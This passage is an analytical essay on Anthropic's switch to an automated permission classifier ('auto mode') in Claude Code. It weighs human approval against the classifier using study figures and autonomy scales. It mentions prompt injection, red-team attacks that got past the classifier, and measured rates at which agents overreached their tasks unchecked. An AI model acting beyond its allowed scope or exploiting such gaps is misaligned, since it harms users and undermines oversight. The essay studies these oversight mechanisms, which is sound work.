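| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | She writes the code and asks for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | She rewrites one file while the agent rewrites another |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | The agent asks which features customers need most |
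| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck, and approves consequential actions | The agent asks before changing the live site |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent changes the live site while she reads the log |

Anthropic's change supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision, because the same model with the same tools can run under either default. The old default made the user an approver of every edit and command, which is more involvement than level 4 requires. Auto mode is harder to place. Safin and Balta point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) that removing a checkpoint moves a system towards level 5 at that step. But the user can still interrupt Claude and redirect it, which the observer at Feng and colleagues' level 5 cannot do. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, an ordinary command has moved from level 5, where the machine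 waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs the person.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. This could force the developer to justify greater autonomy to the outside body. But users can switch modes in Claude Code, so a certificate would have to cover its most permissive mode, whatever the default.

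An evaluator would find an agent's level by first letting it attempt tasks alone, then giving it more help in each round until it succeeded often enough. This measures the least help the agent needs to finish the work, which may be less than it needs to work safely. For example, an agent could speed up the checkout page without help but delete the shop's backups in the process.

### What experienced users chose

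In February, while the default still required approval, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

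Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The shift it describes is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. Even so, they let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

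The default affected these figures, as Anthropic acknowledged. Users previously had to act to give the agent more autonomy, so a session on full auto-approval usually reflected a choice. Under the new default, they have to act to get the approval requests back, so a high rate of auto mode use will be much weaker evidence of what people want. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he had switched to auto mode by June and accepted that any mistake "was on me". He saw the August change differently, because a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

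Whether auto mode adds protection depends on what a person did before. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and auto mode would give those users a check they lacked. A developer who had read every request carefully would lose the protection of their own review. The automatic switch applied to people who had never set a default, both careful readers and people who clicked without looking. People who had set a different default got at most one prompt asking if they wanted to switch.

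### Testers against the automated check

By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic took as a sign that many clicked by reflex. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Neither figure is strong evidence of how carefully users were reviewing. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan because they want something else, and they are less likely to have that reason for rejecting a command that lists the files in a folder.

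The experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

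These rates can be used to apply the approval condition, under which a check is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose one action in 2,000 would do $1,000 of damage, an expected loss of 50 cents per action. A developer takes ten seconds to read each request, which costs 20 cents of her time. The automated check costs 3 cents per action, including the time lost when it blocks something harmless.

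| Who checks | Catch rate | Loss prevented per action | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 8.5 cents | 20 cents |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 6.8 cents | 20 cents |
| Tester after 50 requests | 5% | 2.5 cents | 20 cents |
| Auto mode | 89% | 44.5 cents | 3 cents |

With these numbers, human approval costs more than it saves unless the person catches at least 40% of dangerous commands. If nothing else checked the commands, the average tester's approval would be worthwhile once the average damage exceeded about $2,900. With auto mode already running, the tester would add only six catches in 1,053, so the average damage would have to exceed about $70,000.

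This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But six catches are too few to set a reliable threshold. Someone who sets aside time for one important change should also notice more than someone clicking through her fiftieth request. The damage should include losses to other people as well. In another of Anthropic's examples, auto mode stopped commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs, and a user who counted only her own losses might have undervalued that check.

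### A tired user as the baseline

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a fair baseline for deciding whether to keep the old default, because it describes what many users were doing. The comparison is weaker evidence that software should replace human approval in general, because Anthropic did not compare auto mode with a better human check, which could prompt users much less often or explain the consequences in plain language. The care home manager's comparison of a sensor with one overstretched night worker had the same limitation.

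People can catch more in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. A second group, who decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, blocked 53.9%. The session was short, the descriptions were clear and unwanted actions were common, which makes it easier to pay attention. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's, but they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit of human review.

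Yan's third group shows that a sensible redesign can still fail. Its members wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant then asked about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved, because the study counted any action the task had not called for as unwanted. For example, everyone in the group whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it.

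*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval based on the risk and the user's past approvals. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it stopped asking about low-risk plans but kept its safeguards for security-sensitive files. This would suit a user who had read the requests before approving them. If she had approved them because she was tired, the agent would treat her inattention as consent to more autonomy.

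Other features of Anthropic's experiment could have affected the result in either direction. Testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, or careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who had reached their fiftieth request may have clicked faster from the start.

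Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one. The percentages also depend on which sessions the systems flagged. For example, if they had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall, at 7.2 sessions per 100,000 compared with 6.3.

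Anthropic sells the product and ran most of these tests, although it also hired outsiders. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the classifier, and improvements then reduced the classifier's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

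### The remaining 11% and later tests

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that repeatedly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. But he objected that an 89% catch rate still lets through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

How much the 11% matters depends partly on how much more work people give the agent. In the experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as under the testers' approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers submit only about 25% more sets of code changes. But an agent that runs for hours without stopping may take many more actions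 for each finished piece of work, and some of those runs would go unwatched.

Independent results are less favourable than Anthropic's. In April, before auto mode became the default, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far Claude was allowed to go. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of Claude's actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and had a false-alarm rate of 32%. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload differs from ordinary use. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The result still matters because people often give vague instructions.

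Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on auto mode. One successful attack does not give an average failure rate, but it shows that zero successes in 720 attempts did not mean the agent was secure.

Outsiders also have trouble testing the check. *Ajar* (2026) could measure it only inside Claude Code, because Anthropic has not released its source code, and scored it on fewer cases than it used for rival systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its results would not describe the product Anthropic's customers use.

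Other companies have set different rules for when an agent needs approval. According to flowhat-blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), in March OpenAI's Codex worked by default in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited network access, and asked for approval before going outside it. Cline, another coding agent, let users choose which categories of action needed approval. These settings may have changed since.

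Willison would rather prevent agents from reaching data and tools that could cause harm. Unlike any kind of approval, this still works when the person or the classifier makes a mistake. Safin and Balta similarly treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. For example, a developer could give the agent a copy of the customer database, so that a wrong deletion would destroy only the copy. However, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Some tasks also need access to the real database.

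### Deliberate friction and the case against full autonomy

According to Safin and Balta's summary, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy, so semi-autonomous agents that keep meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

Anthropic's experiment does not refute the general claim made by Mitchell and colleagues. The more autonomous setting let fewer dangerous commands through, but it had a classifier, while the other setting relied on human approval alone. With the classifier running in both, human approval would have made the agent slightly safer, at 89.6% against 89.0%. So small a gain is a weak argument for interrupting people all day, and it might disappear if people trusted the classifier and read less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues'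 conclusion also applies only partly to auto mode, which still lets users intervene.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a different kind of human check. Systems would add "cognitive friction" by making approval take some thought. Routine actions would go ahead without interruption. When the stakes or the uncertainty were high, the person would have to give a reason or do part of the work, and an agent would always need explicit confirmation before doing something irreversible. For example, a developer might have to type the name of the database she was about to delete, and say why, instead of pressing a button.

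Anyone who thinks constant requests protect no one could object that friction would also become a habit, and that developers might paste the same reason every time. Tomašev and colleagues accept that frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, so they would reserve friction for the few actions that need it. Refusing a dangerous action should also stay easy, since making refusal more work can push people towards accepting, as in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment.

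Auto mode already has some friction of this kind. The classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. But for most actions, the classifier alone determines which are serious enough to stop. If it wrongly classifies a deletion as harmless, no request appears, so the user can't refuse it.

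Tomašev and colleagues do not test their proposal. Anthropic could test it by planting dangerous commands as before and putting all testers in auto mode, where only some had to complete a demanding confirmation before every irreversible action. If those testers caught many of the commands that the classifier missed, the case for human approval would be stronger than the six extra catches suggest.

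### Other apps, and who answers for a mistake

Extending the default beyond Claude Code in October is harder to justify on the published evidence. Anthropic says its August data covered only Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. In February, it had described software as unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a user cannot take back a private document that an assistant has sent to the wrong client. Yan's participants are more like these users than Anthropic's testers were. In Yan's study, the group whose requests a model had filtered blocked no more unwanted actions than the group that approved everything.

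People also differ in how much control they have over the setting. An individual can usually switch modes with a keystroke, but an employer can set the default for all its staff or disable auto mode. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The patients or customers whose data an agent handles cannot change the setting.

Under the old default, an employer could point to the user's click when a command did damage. If she caught only one dangerous command in twenty after a long session, putting all the blame on her would make her a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little control over. Auto mode removes a click that made her seem more in control than she was, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement who should bear the loss when the classifier is wrong. Its advice to review high-stakes changes leaves part of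 the responsibility with the user, who has to recognise the danger before she lets the agent start. That is reasonable to expect of an engineer about to change a hospital's live database, but much less reasonable to expect of someone who opened an app to tidy her inbox and never knew that it had stopped asking for her approval.
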